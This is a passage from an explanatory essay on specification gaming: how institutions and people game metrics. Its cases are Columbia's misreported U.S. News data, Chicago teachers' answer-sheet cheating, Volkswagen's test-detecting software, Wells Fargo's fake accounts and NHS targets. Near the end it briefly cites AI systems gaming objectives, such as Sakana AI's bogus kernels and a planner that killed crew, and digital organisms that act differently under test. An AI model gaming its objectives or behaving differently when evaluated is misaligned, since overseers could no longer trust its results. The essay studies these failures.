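U.S. News & World Report, a former news magazine that now mostly publishes rankings, has ranked American colleges since the 1980s, and its ranking is the best known. It combines graduation rates, spending, reputation and other measures into one score, which serves as a proxy for the quality of a college's education. Universities supply many of the figures themselves, so they have had more control over their rank than companies have in Chatbot Arena, where a company can tune its model for the voters but doesn't report the votes.

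A better rank brings more applicants. Wikipedia's *U.S. News & World Report Best Colleges Ranking* cites 2011 research in which a rise of one place led to about 0.9% more applications.

### How the measures become a rank

The measures come in different units, such as dollars, percentages and ratings out of five. U.S. News therefore converts each one to a standardised scale before combining them, as UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking* explains. The usual way to do this is to take a university's figure x, subtract the average for all universities, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the figures vary:

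z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The ranking then multiplies each z by a published weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Finally, U.S. News rescales the totals so that the top university gets 100. A university that is average on a measure gains nothing from it, whatever the measure's weight. Spivey Consulting's *Understanding the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* therefore warns against treating the weights as shares of a university's raw score.

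In the U.S. News rankings published in September 2021, a survey in which university leaders rated other institutions counted for 20% of a university's score. The other 80% was based on numerical data from the universities themselves, according to *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022). Universities had to report some of this data to the government, and sent some directly to U.S. News, which did little to check it.

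### Three ways to have more small classes

Class size counted for 8% of the ranking, and universities earned the most credit for classes with fewer than 20 students. A university could raise its score by reporting false class sizes. It could also move a few students so that more classes had just under 20, which the rules allowed, or make a real improvement by hiring teachers and teaching students in smaller groups.

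In 2009 an administrator at Clemson University in South Carolina told a conference that the university had cut classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19, while letting a class of 55 grow to 70. The larger class was already in the bottom band, for 50 students or more, so it could grow without affecting the university's U.S. News score.

To show what this measure misses, Thaddeus gives the extreme example of a hypothetical university with 90 classes of 5 students and 10 classes of 500. It can truthfully report that 90% of its classes are small, but 92% of its class places (5,000 of 5,450) are in the classes of 500. He suggests instead using the class size below which half of all enrolments fall. He estimated that this was 43 students at Columbia University in autumn 2021.

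False reporting is closest to reward tampering, because the university changes the recorded figure without changing the teaching. Trimming classes exploits a badly designed measure. The difference matters when fixing the rankings, because an audit can catch a false figure but not a class trimmed to 19 students, whose size is reported accurately.

### Columbia's figures

Columbia was 18th when it first appeared in the ranking in 1988 and had climbed to 2nd by September 2021. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, compared the figures behind this rise with other information the university had published. He released his results in February 2022.

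| Measure | Weight | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 8% for class size overall | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | Included above | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with a terminal degree | 3% | 100% | At most about 96% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |
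| Spending on instruction | Part of a 10% measure | $3.1 billion | About $2 billion in Columbia's own accounts |

Most leading universities publish their class sizes on a standard form called the Common Data Set, but Columbia did not, so Thaddeus counted enrolments in its online directory of classes. He left out laboratory sections, reading courses and other classes that the rules exclude. He couldn't tell which of 939 graduate-level classes included undergraduates, so he calculated the class-size percentages twice, once with all of these classes and once with none. Byrne (2022) reports in *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank* that Columbia objected to the use of the directory because it was not an official record of enrolment.

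A terminal degree is the highest degree usually awarded in a field, often a doctorate. Thaddeus found 69 full-time faculty members at Columbia's main undergraduate college who didn't have one. Even if all the rest of Columbia's 1,602 full-time, non-medical faculty had one, the share with terminal degrees would be (1,602 − 69)/1,602, or about 96%. One of the 69 was the novelist Orhan Pamuk, who has a Nobel Prize, and replacing him with almost anyone who had a doctorate would have raised that share.

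Columbia told U.S. News that it had 173 part-time faculty outside medicine, but told the government that it had 1,662. Thaddeus found that the two definitions of part-time faculty differed far too little to explain the gap.

The student-faculty ratio is less clear-cut. U.S. News's rules require universities to count graduate students unless their programmes are entirely separate from undergraduate teaching, and Columbia appears to have left them out. But according to Thaddeus, all of the top ten universities leave them out, and the government's instructions for the same ratio are looser. Many less prestigious universities count their graduate students, which makes their ratios look worse.

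The spending figure depended on how Columbia classified medical care. Columbia told the government that it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements for the same year show about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, and another $1.2 billion for patient care. The government report has no entry for patient care, but the totals in the two documents match to the dollar.

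Columbia replied that its medical faculty may be training students while they treat patients. Some surely are, but Thaddeus points out that the faculty handled about 2.3 million patient visits in a year when Columbia had 647 medical students, or more than 3,500 visits per student. In its report to the government, New York University listed patient care separately from instruction. Classifying spending as instruction also helped Columbia under the U.S. News formula, which multiplied research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates. That share was about a third at Columbia, so a dollar recorded as instruction counted about three times as much as a dollar recorded as research.

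Thaddeus found no false figures for Columbia's graduation rates, but the ranking left out transfer students, who made up more than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates in 2020. With them included, Columbia's six-year graduation rate would have fallen from 96% to 92%, and its rank on that measure from 6th to 26th. He thinks the omission gave Columbia a reason to admit more transfer students and offer them less financial aid, though he concedes that this is hard to prove. Columbia also earned tuition from these students, so it had a reason to admit them anyway.

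### How much the false figures were worth

In September 2022 Columbia admitted that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and terminal degrees, according to KVIA. It began publishing Common Data Sets, which showed that 57% of its classes in autumn 2021 were small, a lower share than Thaddeus had estimated. Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* gives the share of faculty with terminal degrees as 95.3%.

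The effect on the total depends on how widely universities vary on each measure, which can't be determined from U.S. News's weights. The following example assumes standard deviations of 15 percentage points for small classes and 10 for terminal degrees. It also assumes that the highest and lowest weighted totals are 3.5 apart, so each point on the 100-point scale is worth 0.035. For simplicity, it uses the share of small classes as the whole class-size measure.

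| Measure | Reported | Corrected | Overstatement in standard deviations | Multiplied by weight | Points gained out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classes | 82.5% | 57.0% | 25.5 / 15 = 1.70 | 1.70 × 0.08 = 0.136 | 3.9 |
| Terminal degrees | 100% | 95.3% | 4.7 / 10 = 0.47 | 0.47 × 0.03 = 0.014 | 0.4 |

Almost all of the gain comes from class size. The 57% is from a later term than the reported figures, so the true gain may have been smaller. With Thaddeus's highest estimate, 66.9%, the gain falls to about 2.4 points. Even that could matter at the top of the rankings, where one point separated first place from second in the edition published in September 2026.

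Columbia's later fall of 16 places does not measure the effect either, because it combines the correction with a change in data sources. On 30 June 2022, the university announced that it would not submit data that year while it reviewed its figures (Boyce 2022, *Provost Mary Boyce’s Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report’s Undergraduate Survey*). U.S. News removed Columbia's rank in July, then placed it 18th in September. TaxProf Blog (2022) quotes an article reporting that U.S. News ranks colleges even when they don't send data, so it had to use other sources for some of Columbia's figures. Drozdowski (2022), in *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking*, suggests that U.S. News may also have been punishing Columbia, but offers no evidence.

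Drozdowski writes that Columbia admitted to "falsifying" its data, which goes further than the university's statement. Every discrepancy Thaddeus found was in Columbia's favour, so random mistakes are an unlikely explanation. That doesn't prove that anyone set out to deceive, because an office that investigates only disappointing figures will also end up with errors that favour the university.

Students sued, claiming that the false data had enticed them to enrol and let Columbia overcharge them. In June 2025 the university agreed to pay $9 million, subject to a judge's approval, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News* (2025). The agreement covered about 22,000 former undergraduates. If all of them applied, each would get about $273 after lawyers' fees, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission Of Incorrect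 Data* (2025).

### Fraud at Temple's business school

A court found that misreporting at Temple University's business school in Philadelphia was intentional. U.S. News had ranked the school's online MBA first in the country for four years in a row. The school had reported that all of the programme's new students had submitted scores from the GMAT, the usual entrance test, when only about a fifth had. This mattered because U.S. News gave less credit for a high average score if too few students had taken the test.

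In 2021 a federal jury convicted Moshe Porat, the school's former dean, of conspiracy and wire fraud. In March 2022 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. Few cases in this field have such good evidence of what someone knew and intended, but criminal trials are too slow and expensive to use for routinely checking rankings data.

### Admissions without false figures

Colleges can also change their admissions figures without misreporting anything. The ranking used to include the acceptance rate, the share of applicants a college admits, and the yield, the share of admitted students who enrol. A low acceptance rate and a high yield both suggest that students want to attend the college.

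In this invented example, a college needs 1,500 new students. It has 20,000 applicants, and normally 30% of those it admits will enrol.

| Policy | Applicants | Admitted | Acceptance rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary admissions | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 30% |
| Attracting 5,000 more applicants and refusing them all | 25,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Filling half the places through early decision | 20,000 | 3,250 | 16% | 46% |
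| Rejecting 1,000 strong applicants who would probably go elsewhere | 20,000 | 4,125 | 21% | 36% |

Every policy fills the same 1,500 places. Early decision has the largest effect because its applicants promise to attend if admitted, so the college needs only 750 offers to fill 750 places. The last row depends on the assumptions that only 50 of the 1,000 strong applicants would have enrolled and that the college can replace those 50 by admitting 125 others, each with a 40% chance of enrolling.

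The best evidence on universities soliciting hopeless applications comes from Harvard, whose admissions records became public through a lawsuit. *Recruit to Reject?* (2022), by the economists Peter Arcidiacono, Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom, found that Harvard had encouraged applications from many students who had practically no chance of admission, particularly African Americans. The finding covers only one university and is poor evidence that rankings caused the practice. The paper also shows that the extra applications brought the acceptance rates of different racial groups closer together, which would be a separate reason for the policy.

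*The Early Admissions Game* (2003), by Christopher Avery, Andrew Fairbanks and Richard Zeckhauser, used admissions records from 14 selective colleges to show that applying early improved a student's chances about as much as an extra 100 points on the SAT, the main American entrance test. Colleges therefore favoured early applicants, but they had reasons besides rankings to do so, since early decision makes enrolment easier to predict and brings in students who are keen to attend.

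Colleges rarely admit to rejecting applicants for being too good, so researchers look for a dip in admission rates among strong candidates. *A Revealed Preference Ranking of U.S. Colleges and Universities* (2013), by Avery and three colleagues, reports such a dip at Princeton, where applicants with very high test scores were less likely to be admitted than some with slightly lower scores. The chance of admission rose again at the very top. The study found no such dip at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Princeton pattern is consistent with a college avoiding applicants who would probably choose a rival, but essays, recommendations or other qualities missing from the data could also explain it. The students applied around 2000, so the study doesn't show what Princeton does now.

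Test-optional colleges let applicants withhold their test scores. If half of a college's new students scored 1,400 on the SAT and the other half scored 1,200, the true average is 1,300. If only the higher-scoring half submit their scores, the college reports an average of 1,400.

*The Test-Optional Movement at America's Selective Liberal Arts Colleges* (2015), by Andrew Belasco, Kelly Rosinger and James Hearn, found that colleges that went test-optional received more applications and reported higher scores, but did not enrol a more diverse group of students. Christopher Bennett's *Untested Admissions* (2022), which covered a later and broader set of private colleges, did find modest increases in students from poorer families and underrepresented groups. The finding that reported scores rose is well supported, but it doesn't show that colleges adopted the policy to raise them.

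U.S. News used to reduce a college's test results in its rankings formula if too few students had submitted scores. It dropped this penalty in 2022, according to its *Key Changes in How the 2022-2023 Best Colleges Rankings Were Calculated* (2022). Scores then counted in full if at least half of new students had reported them. If fewer than half had done so in both that year and an earlier one, U.S. News ignored the scores and moved their 5% weight to graduation rates and high school standing. This is fairer to colleges with few scores, but a college where 51% of students report scores can still get full credit for an average that leaves out the other 49%.

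U.S. News dropped yield from its formula in 2003, after critics had blamed it for encouraging early decision, and dropped acceptance rate in 2018. Both measures had little direct effect on the rankings. Juniata College's *美国新闻和世界报道排名侧重点* describes an older formula in which acceptance rate made up 10% of a selectivity score weighted at 12.5%, or 1.25% of the total. Colleges still have reasons to keep their acceptance rates low, because applicants and newspapers treat a low rate as a sign of prestige. In September 2026, for example, The Miami Hurricane's *UM climbs nine spots in 2027 U.S. News rankings* reported the University of Miami's acceptance rate along with its new rank.

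### How rankings changed law schools

Institutions that report their data honestly can still change their priorities to suit a ranking. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this at American law schools, mainly by interviewing staff. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, and some spent heavily on brochures for the people at other schools who rated them. Career offices spent more time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, which left less time for helping students find work.

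Some of these changes made earlier rankings come true. A school that fell in the rankings could lose strong applicants and donors, and so become worse in the ways the ranking had suggested. The reputation survey can have a similar effect, since a dean who knows little about another school may rate it partly by last year's rank. Espeland and Sauder's interviews are good evidence of how the pressure worked inside schools, but they can't measure how much of each change the rankings caused. U.S. News ranked nearly all law schools on a single list, so they may feel the pressure more than universities do.

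Employment figures were easier for law schools to manipulate. For years, U.S. News asked what share of graduates had a job nine months after leaving, and counted a part-time restaurant job the same as a job at a law firm. Some schools also hired their own unemployed graduates for short periods that included the date of the count. Even accurate figures could therefore be a poor guide to applicants' chances of becoming lawyers.

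The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, later made them report part-time, short-term and school-funded jobs separately, and U.S. News gave such jobs less weight. This removed much of the benefit of temporary hiring, but the new formula also discounted fellowships that Yale's law school funded to place graduates in public-interest work. In 2023, after Yale and many other schools had stopped cooperating with the ranking, U.S. News restored full weight to long-term fellowships of this kind.

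### Withdrawals and new formulas

The law school boycott began in November 2022, and several leading medical schools followed. BestColleges' *U.S. News Adjusts Rankings Methodology, Emphasizes Diversity* notes that the boycott left the undergraduate ranking largely unaffected. Withdrawing doesn't remove a university from the list. U.S. News continued to rank Columbia after it stopped taking part in the undergraduate ranking in 2023. Wake Forest University (2023) reports that one in five institutions provided no data for that year's edition.

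U.S. News itself made much larger changes in 2023. It dropped class size and terminal degrees, the two measures that Columbia had admitted misreporting, along with alumni giving, high school standing and the share of graduates with federal loans. It also gave more weight to graduation rates and added a measure of graduates' earnings. In *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, Kelchen (2023) found that U.S. News's promise to stop relying on data from colleges was "mostly true".

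BestColleges' *U.S. News 2024 Rankings Reveal Few Surprises* reports that the weight of the student-faculty ratio rose from 1% to 3%. This change seems to have been a step backwards, because Thaddeus had found that the top ten universities were apparently calculating the ratio in ways that favoured them.

The new formula also changed the ranks of universities that had done nothing differently. Brandeis University complained in *U.S. News and World Report Ranking* (2023) that many of the changes hurt private institutions, which tend to have small classes. The complaint is fair if small classes help students, because the ranking stopped rewarding small classes. However, the old measure had rewarded Columbia for claiming to have small classes and Clemson for moving a few students around.

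U.S. News defends the ranking as a starting point for families, who otherwise have to compare hundreds of colleges on their own. Its chief executive, Eric Gertler, argued in 2023 that elite schools objected to it because they didn't want an outsider to hold them accountable. His argument has some merit, since Columbia's class sizes became public only after the ranking had drawn attention to them. But U.S. News published the figures without noticing the problem, which Thaddeus found. U.S. News also says that small changes in rank are often statistically insignificant, according to Pepperdine Graphic's *Pepperdine Improves Four Spots in 2027 College Rankings*. That caution is sensible, but a numbered list encourages readers to ignore it.

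The edition published in September 2026 replaced graduates' debt with a measure of how much they earn compared with other graduates in the same subject. MIT took first place, ending Princeton's 15-year run, and Columbia tied for 12th. HK01's *2027最新美國大學排名大洗牌* attributes the change at the top mainly to the formula, since Princeton had done very well on debt and MIT came first on the new measure. The earnings figures come from the government, so colleges can't misreport them, and because the measure compares graduates within a subject, a college gains little by enrolling more engineers. It could still raise its score by choosing applicants who would earn high salaries wherever they studied.

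## Targets in hospitals, schools, companies and pest control

A university that falls in a ranking may lose applicants and donors. People who miss a target set by a government or an employer can lose their jobs, and a company that misses one can lose the right to sell its product. Small rewards can also lead people to game a target, as a bounty of one cent per rat tail did in colonial Hanoi.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

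The historian Michael Vann's *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003) uses French colonial archives to describe a rat bounty in Hanoi. In 1902 French officials there wanted fewer rats because they feared plague, and the city's new sewers were an ideal place for rats to breed. They first hired rat catchers, who killed more than 20,000 on one day in June. When that didn't solve the problem, officials offered the public one cent per rat and asked only for the tail, so they wouldn't have to dispose of the carcasses.

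Before long, officials noticed live rats with no tails. People were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed and supply more tails. Health inspectors also discovered people raising rats on the edge of the city. The administration then ended the bounty.

If a female rat raises eight young after losing her tail, she is worth nine cents instead of one. A trapper who releases her has to share the eight cents for her young with every other trapper in the city, while someone who keeps her in a cage can collect it all. Paying only for whole carcasses would therefore have stopped people from releasing tailless rats, but breeding would still have been profitable. The officials wanted fewer living rats, which they had no easy way to count.

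Vann's evidence comes from colonial officials, who had a low opinion of the people they governed. It is better evidence that the fraud happened than of how common it was. It is still much stronger than the evidence for the familiar story about a cobra bounty in Delhi.

### Changed answers in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to attach serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, to get children to learn more. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and the city could close a school that didn't improve and dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade.

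In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for classes where teachers or administrators had cheated, for example by changing pupils' answer sheets. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave between 1993 and 2000, but not the sheets, so they couldn't look for erasures and instead combined two other signs of cheating.

The first sign is a jump in scores that doesn't last. Children who have learned more should keep much of the gain, while changed answers leave them no better prepared for the next exam. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and calculated

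(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

An average class, ranked 0.5 in both years, gets 0.5. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 this year and 0.5 the next, which gives 1.15. If the second rank is instead 0.05 because the gain has vanished, the result is about 1.8.

The second sign is an unusual pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used four measures of this:

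- how unlikely it was that a group of pupils would give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions
- how closely pupils' answers matched over the whole test
- whether the answers matched much more closely on some questions than on others
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right

Either sign can occur in an honest class. A teacher may have spent months on fractions, for instance, or the class may have had a lucky day. In most classes the two signs had little to do with each other, but among those with the most suspicious answers, short-lived jumps suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt used the classes in the middle of the range to predict how many such jumps would occur without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. If they expected 60 jumps in a group of classes and found 160, they would estimate that about 100 had cheated, without having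 to say which ones. (These numbers are invented.)

They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. The figure ranged from 3.4% to 5.6%, depending on what they counted as suspicious. The estimate is probably too low, because the method misses moderate cheating. When they altered three answers for a quarter of the pupils in a class, the method detected the change only 4% of the time. It rarely flagged simulated good teachers as cheaters.

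In 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives average reading gains since the previous year, except for the randomly chosen classes, where it combines reading and maths.

| Classes | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
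| Large gains but ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost more than half their gain, while the classes with apparently good teachers lost nothing. This result is strong evidence that the method works and is much more direct than the original estimate. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that the schools fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

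After the new policies began, cheating rose in low-scoring classes but not in average or high-scoring ones, which faced little threat from the policies. It rose even though the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the study.

Jacob and Levitt think proper test security could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. It wouldn't stop teachers from neglecting subjects the test leaves out, or schools from suspending disruptive pupils during the exam period, which other researchers had also documented.

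### A car that recognised the test

Unlike Chicago's teachers, who had to cheat on each new exam, Volkswagen could build the cheating into its cars. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help to form smog. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that it meets a limit on these emissions. The official test is done in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers, and the result serves as a proxy for pollution on the road.

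The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that some Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels contained software to detect emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. The agency's formal notice to Volkswagen in 2015 listed the clues the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The official test follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers, where nobody has to steer, so the software could recognise it quite easily.

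The standard allowed 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxide per mile. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times that much, or about 2.8 grams per mile.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, discovered the gap in 2014 by measuring cars' exhaust on the road with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen offered a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and found little improvement. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests.

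Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the first allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges there and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, in addition to much larger civil settlements.

Like Ofria's digital organisms, the cars behaved differently during tests, but Volkswagen's engineers had designed them to do so. A stricter limit wouldn't have solved this, because the cars could already switch to cleaner settings in the laboratory. The regulators needed a test that the software couldn't detect. The EPA told manufacturers in 2015 that it would add less predictable tests, and the European Union introduced on-road testing in 2017.

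### Bank accounts that customers hadn't requested

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, told investors that it sold customers only what they needed. Its main evidence was the cross-sell metric, the average number of products per household. A customer who holds several accounts at one bank may well be satisfied with it, but employees can also raise the average by opening accounts that customers don't know about.

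Wells Fargo gave branch staff sales goals, and many believed they would lose their jobs for missing them. In a statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the bank admitted that thousands of employees had responded with fraud, identity theft or false records, or by selling products of little or no value. People at the bank called many of these practices "gaming". Staff forged signatures and created PINs for debit cards that customers hadn't ordered. Since a new account counted only if it contained money, they also moved money into it from the customer's other accounts, which was known as "simulated funding". Some entered false contact details so that customers wouldn't find out.

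The fake accounts also made later goals harder to reach, because managers usually set each year's goal by adding growth to the previous year's sales. Suppose a branch can honestly sell 90 products a year but reports 100, and has to grow by 10% annually. It needs 20 fake sales in the second year to reach 110, and 31 in the third to reach 121.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how Soviet factory managers under the same kind of rule avoided exceeding their targets by much, because planners would then raise the next year's target. Wells Fargo's staff had less opportunity to hold back because many couldn't meet even their current goals honestly.

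Senior managers in the retail bank knew about the gaming as early as 2002. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004, but the managers continued to raise most sales goals until 2013. They also inflated the cross-sell metric. It grew by 0.11 products per household in 2013, but 0.04 of that came from adding a type of account it had previously left out. The rest came from accounts nobody had used for at least a year. Investors didn't learn about the change.

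The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure at Wells Fargo in 2013. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank dismissed more than 5,300 employees for sales misconduct, nearly all of them branch staff rather than senior managers. The scale of the problem became public in September 2016, when the bank settled with two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles for $185 million. It then ended product sales goals for branch staff. In 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal case if it met their conditions for three years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

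An outside firm reviewed more than 165 million accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016. Wells Fargo (2017) reported that about 3.5 million of them, or 2%, were "potentially unauthorized", and that about 190,000 had incurred fees. Consumer Reports dropped the word "potentially", which matters because the firm judged accounts by how people had used them, so the total probably includes some that customers had requested and then ignored. The total also excludes accounts opened before 2009 and unwanted products that staff had persuaded customers to accept.

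### Eight minutes and four hours in the English health service

The record of targets in England's National Health Service is more mixed than that of Wells Fargo, whose fake accounts gave customers nothing useful. From 2001 the government gave each health organisation an annual rating of zero to three stars, based mainly on a few key targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror".

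Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only 40%. After the target became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03.

Part of this improvement came from altered records. Government inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Normally the number of responses falls gradually as times get longer. In the altered records it rose to a sharp spike at eight minutes and then dropped, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. A service that answers 700 of 1,000 calls in under eight minutes, and another 100 within the next minute, can raise its result from 70% to 75% by changing 50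 of those 100 records.

Services also differed in which calls they included. Some classed fewer than 10% of emergencies as immediately life-threatening and others more than 50%, and it wasn't always clear when timing should start. Some services reportedly moved ambulances from rural areas to towns, where they could reach more people in time. This would have produced genuinely faster responses in towns, but rural patients would have waited longer.

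Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target, which could delay those ambulances in reaching other emergencies. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients they were admitting, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

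Yet waits almost certainly did fall. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, although more people were using them. Hospitals supplied those figures, but in patient surveys the share who said they had spent less than four hours there also rose, from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96%, so the real improvement was probably smaller than the official figures showed.

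Comparing England with the rest of the UK also suggests that the targets worked. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. Official figures for March 2003 show that almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. LSE, the London university where Bevan works, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that targets and terror reduced English waiting times. Auditors who checked 41 hospital organisations found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three, but misreporting would have had to be far more common to explain the whole difference.

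The gains led to serious harm elsewhere. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Bevan and Hood wanted regular audits of the data, more inspection visits and some randomness in what inspectors measured, so that managers couldn't prepare only for known targets. The government published its last star ratings in 2005, but Bevan and Hood thought the system that replaced them would make gaming harder to detect. England improved its ambulance targets in 2017 by replacing the eight-minute target with targets for the average response time and for the time within which crews reach 90% of patients, so a crew that has missed eight minutes still has a reason to hurry.

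### When one task is measured and another is not

The cancelled eye appointments fit a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models mostly dealt with how much to pay someone for doing more of a single task. Holmström and Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task encourages the worker to do more of it, but can leave less time and energy for the others.

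In this invented example, a clinic wants its staff to see new patients and follow up old ones, but can measure only the first. A doctor spends x hours a week on new patients and y hours on follow-ups, and the clinic pays a bonus of b for each hour of x. The doctor chooses x and y to make this total as large as possible:

bx + 6x + 6y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

The doctor gets 6 units of satisfaction from each hour of either task. The squared terms represent growing tiredness, and the last term means that time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

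x = 4 + 4b/3

y = 4 − 2b/3

So each extra unit of bonus adds 1⅓ hours with new patients and removes ⅔ of an hour of follow-up.

| Bonus per hour | Hours with new patients | Hours of follow-up | Benefit if both tasks are equally valuable | Benefit if follow-up is worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In both cases, the clinic's records would show new-patient hours rising from 4 to 12, but patients as a whole benefit in the first case and lose out in the second. The doctor gives up one hour of follow-up for every two extra hours with new patients, so patients as a whole break even when an hour of follow-up is worth twice as much as an hour with a new patient.

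These totals don't include the doctor's tiredness. If an hour of either task is worth 6 units to patients, and the doctor's satisfaction and tiredness also count, the combined benefit is 78 with a moderate bonus of 3, but 72 with either no bonus or a strong bonus of 6.

Holmström and Milgrom's general formula gives the same answer. If v₁ is the value of an hour on the measured task and v₂ the value of an hour on the other, the best bonus in this example is

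(v₁ − ½v₂) / (1 + ¾rσ²)

where σ² is the amount of random error in the measure and r is how much the doctor dislikes uncertain pay. With no random error and both values equal to 6, the best bonus is 3. It shrinks as the measure gets noisier or the neglected task becomes more valuable, and it reaches zero when v₂ is twice v₁. At that point, a fixed salary is best.

A fixed salary works only if the doctor is willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The clinic could then pay one doctor a bonus for seeing new patients without giving the doctor who handles follow-ups a reason to neglect them.

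The model explains neglect better than fraud, because a teacher who changes answer sheets isn't choosing between two useful tasks. One can treat falsification as a third task that raises the measure but has no value, or has negative value, as with breeding rats. If falsification is easier than the real work, a stronger incentive may produce mostly falsification. Audits and retests then help by making it riskier, even if they don't improve what the target measures.

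A gamed target can still be better than no target if it produces enough real improvement in something important and the work it displaces is less valuable. Hanoi's bounty probably failed this test because it paid people to keep rats alive. The English waiting-time targets are much easier to defend, since long waits had been a problem for decades and the real reductions seem to have been large.

But nobody measured most of the care that had no target, so the total effect is uncertain. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care. This is mildly reassuring, because if the hospitals that did best on the targets had severely neglected other care, the relationship should have been negative. It also means patients couldn't use the stars to find better intensive care.

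## How reliable the examples are and what they can prove

The evidence for documented cases of specification gaming varies widely in quality. The best-supported cases come from experiments and records that outsiders can check. Sakana AI released its kernels, so other people could run them and find that some were bogus. Chicago's schools retested the classes that Jacob and Levitt suspected of cheating.

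First-hand accounts are weaker evidence, because someone who was there usually knows what the system did but may misremember the order of events or guess wrongly at the cause. Foerster's memory of the StarCraft boundary exploit, for instance, doesn't match the order of events in *AI Finds A Way*. Dharna and colleagues make such accounts easier to check by separating the researchers' own words from the narration and listing a source for each anecdote.

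Some stories have no identifiable witness. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen lists examples of faulty objectives. One, about an image classifier that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on a hard drive, comes from a comment on the discussion site Hacker News. Another, about a Mars mission planner that saved supplies by killing two thirds of the crew, is credited only to a username. Either could be true, but readers have little evidence to judge by.

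### The network that was supposed to find tanks

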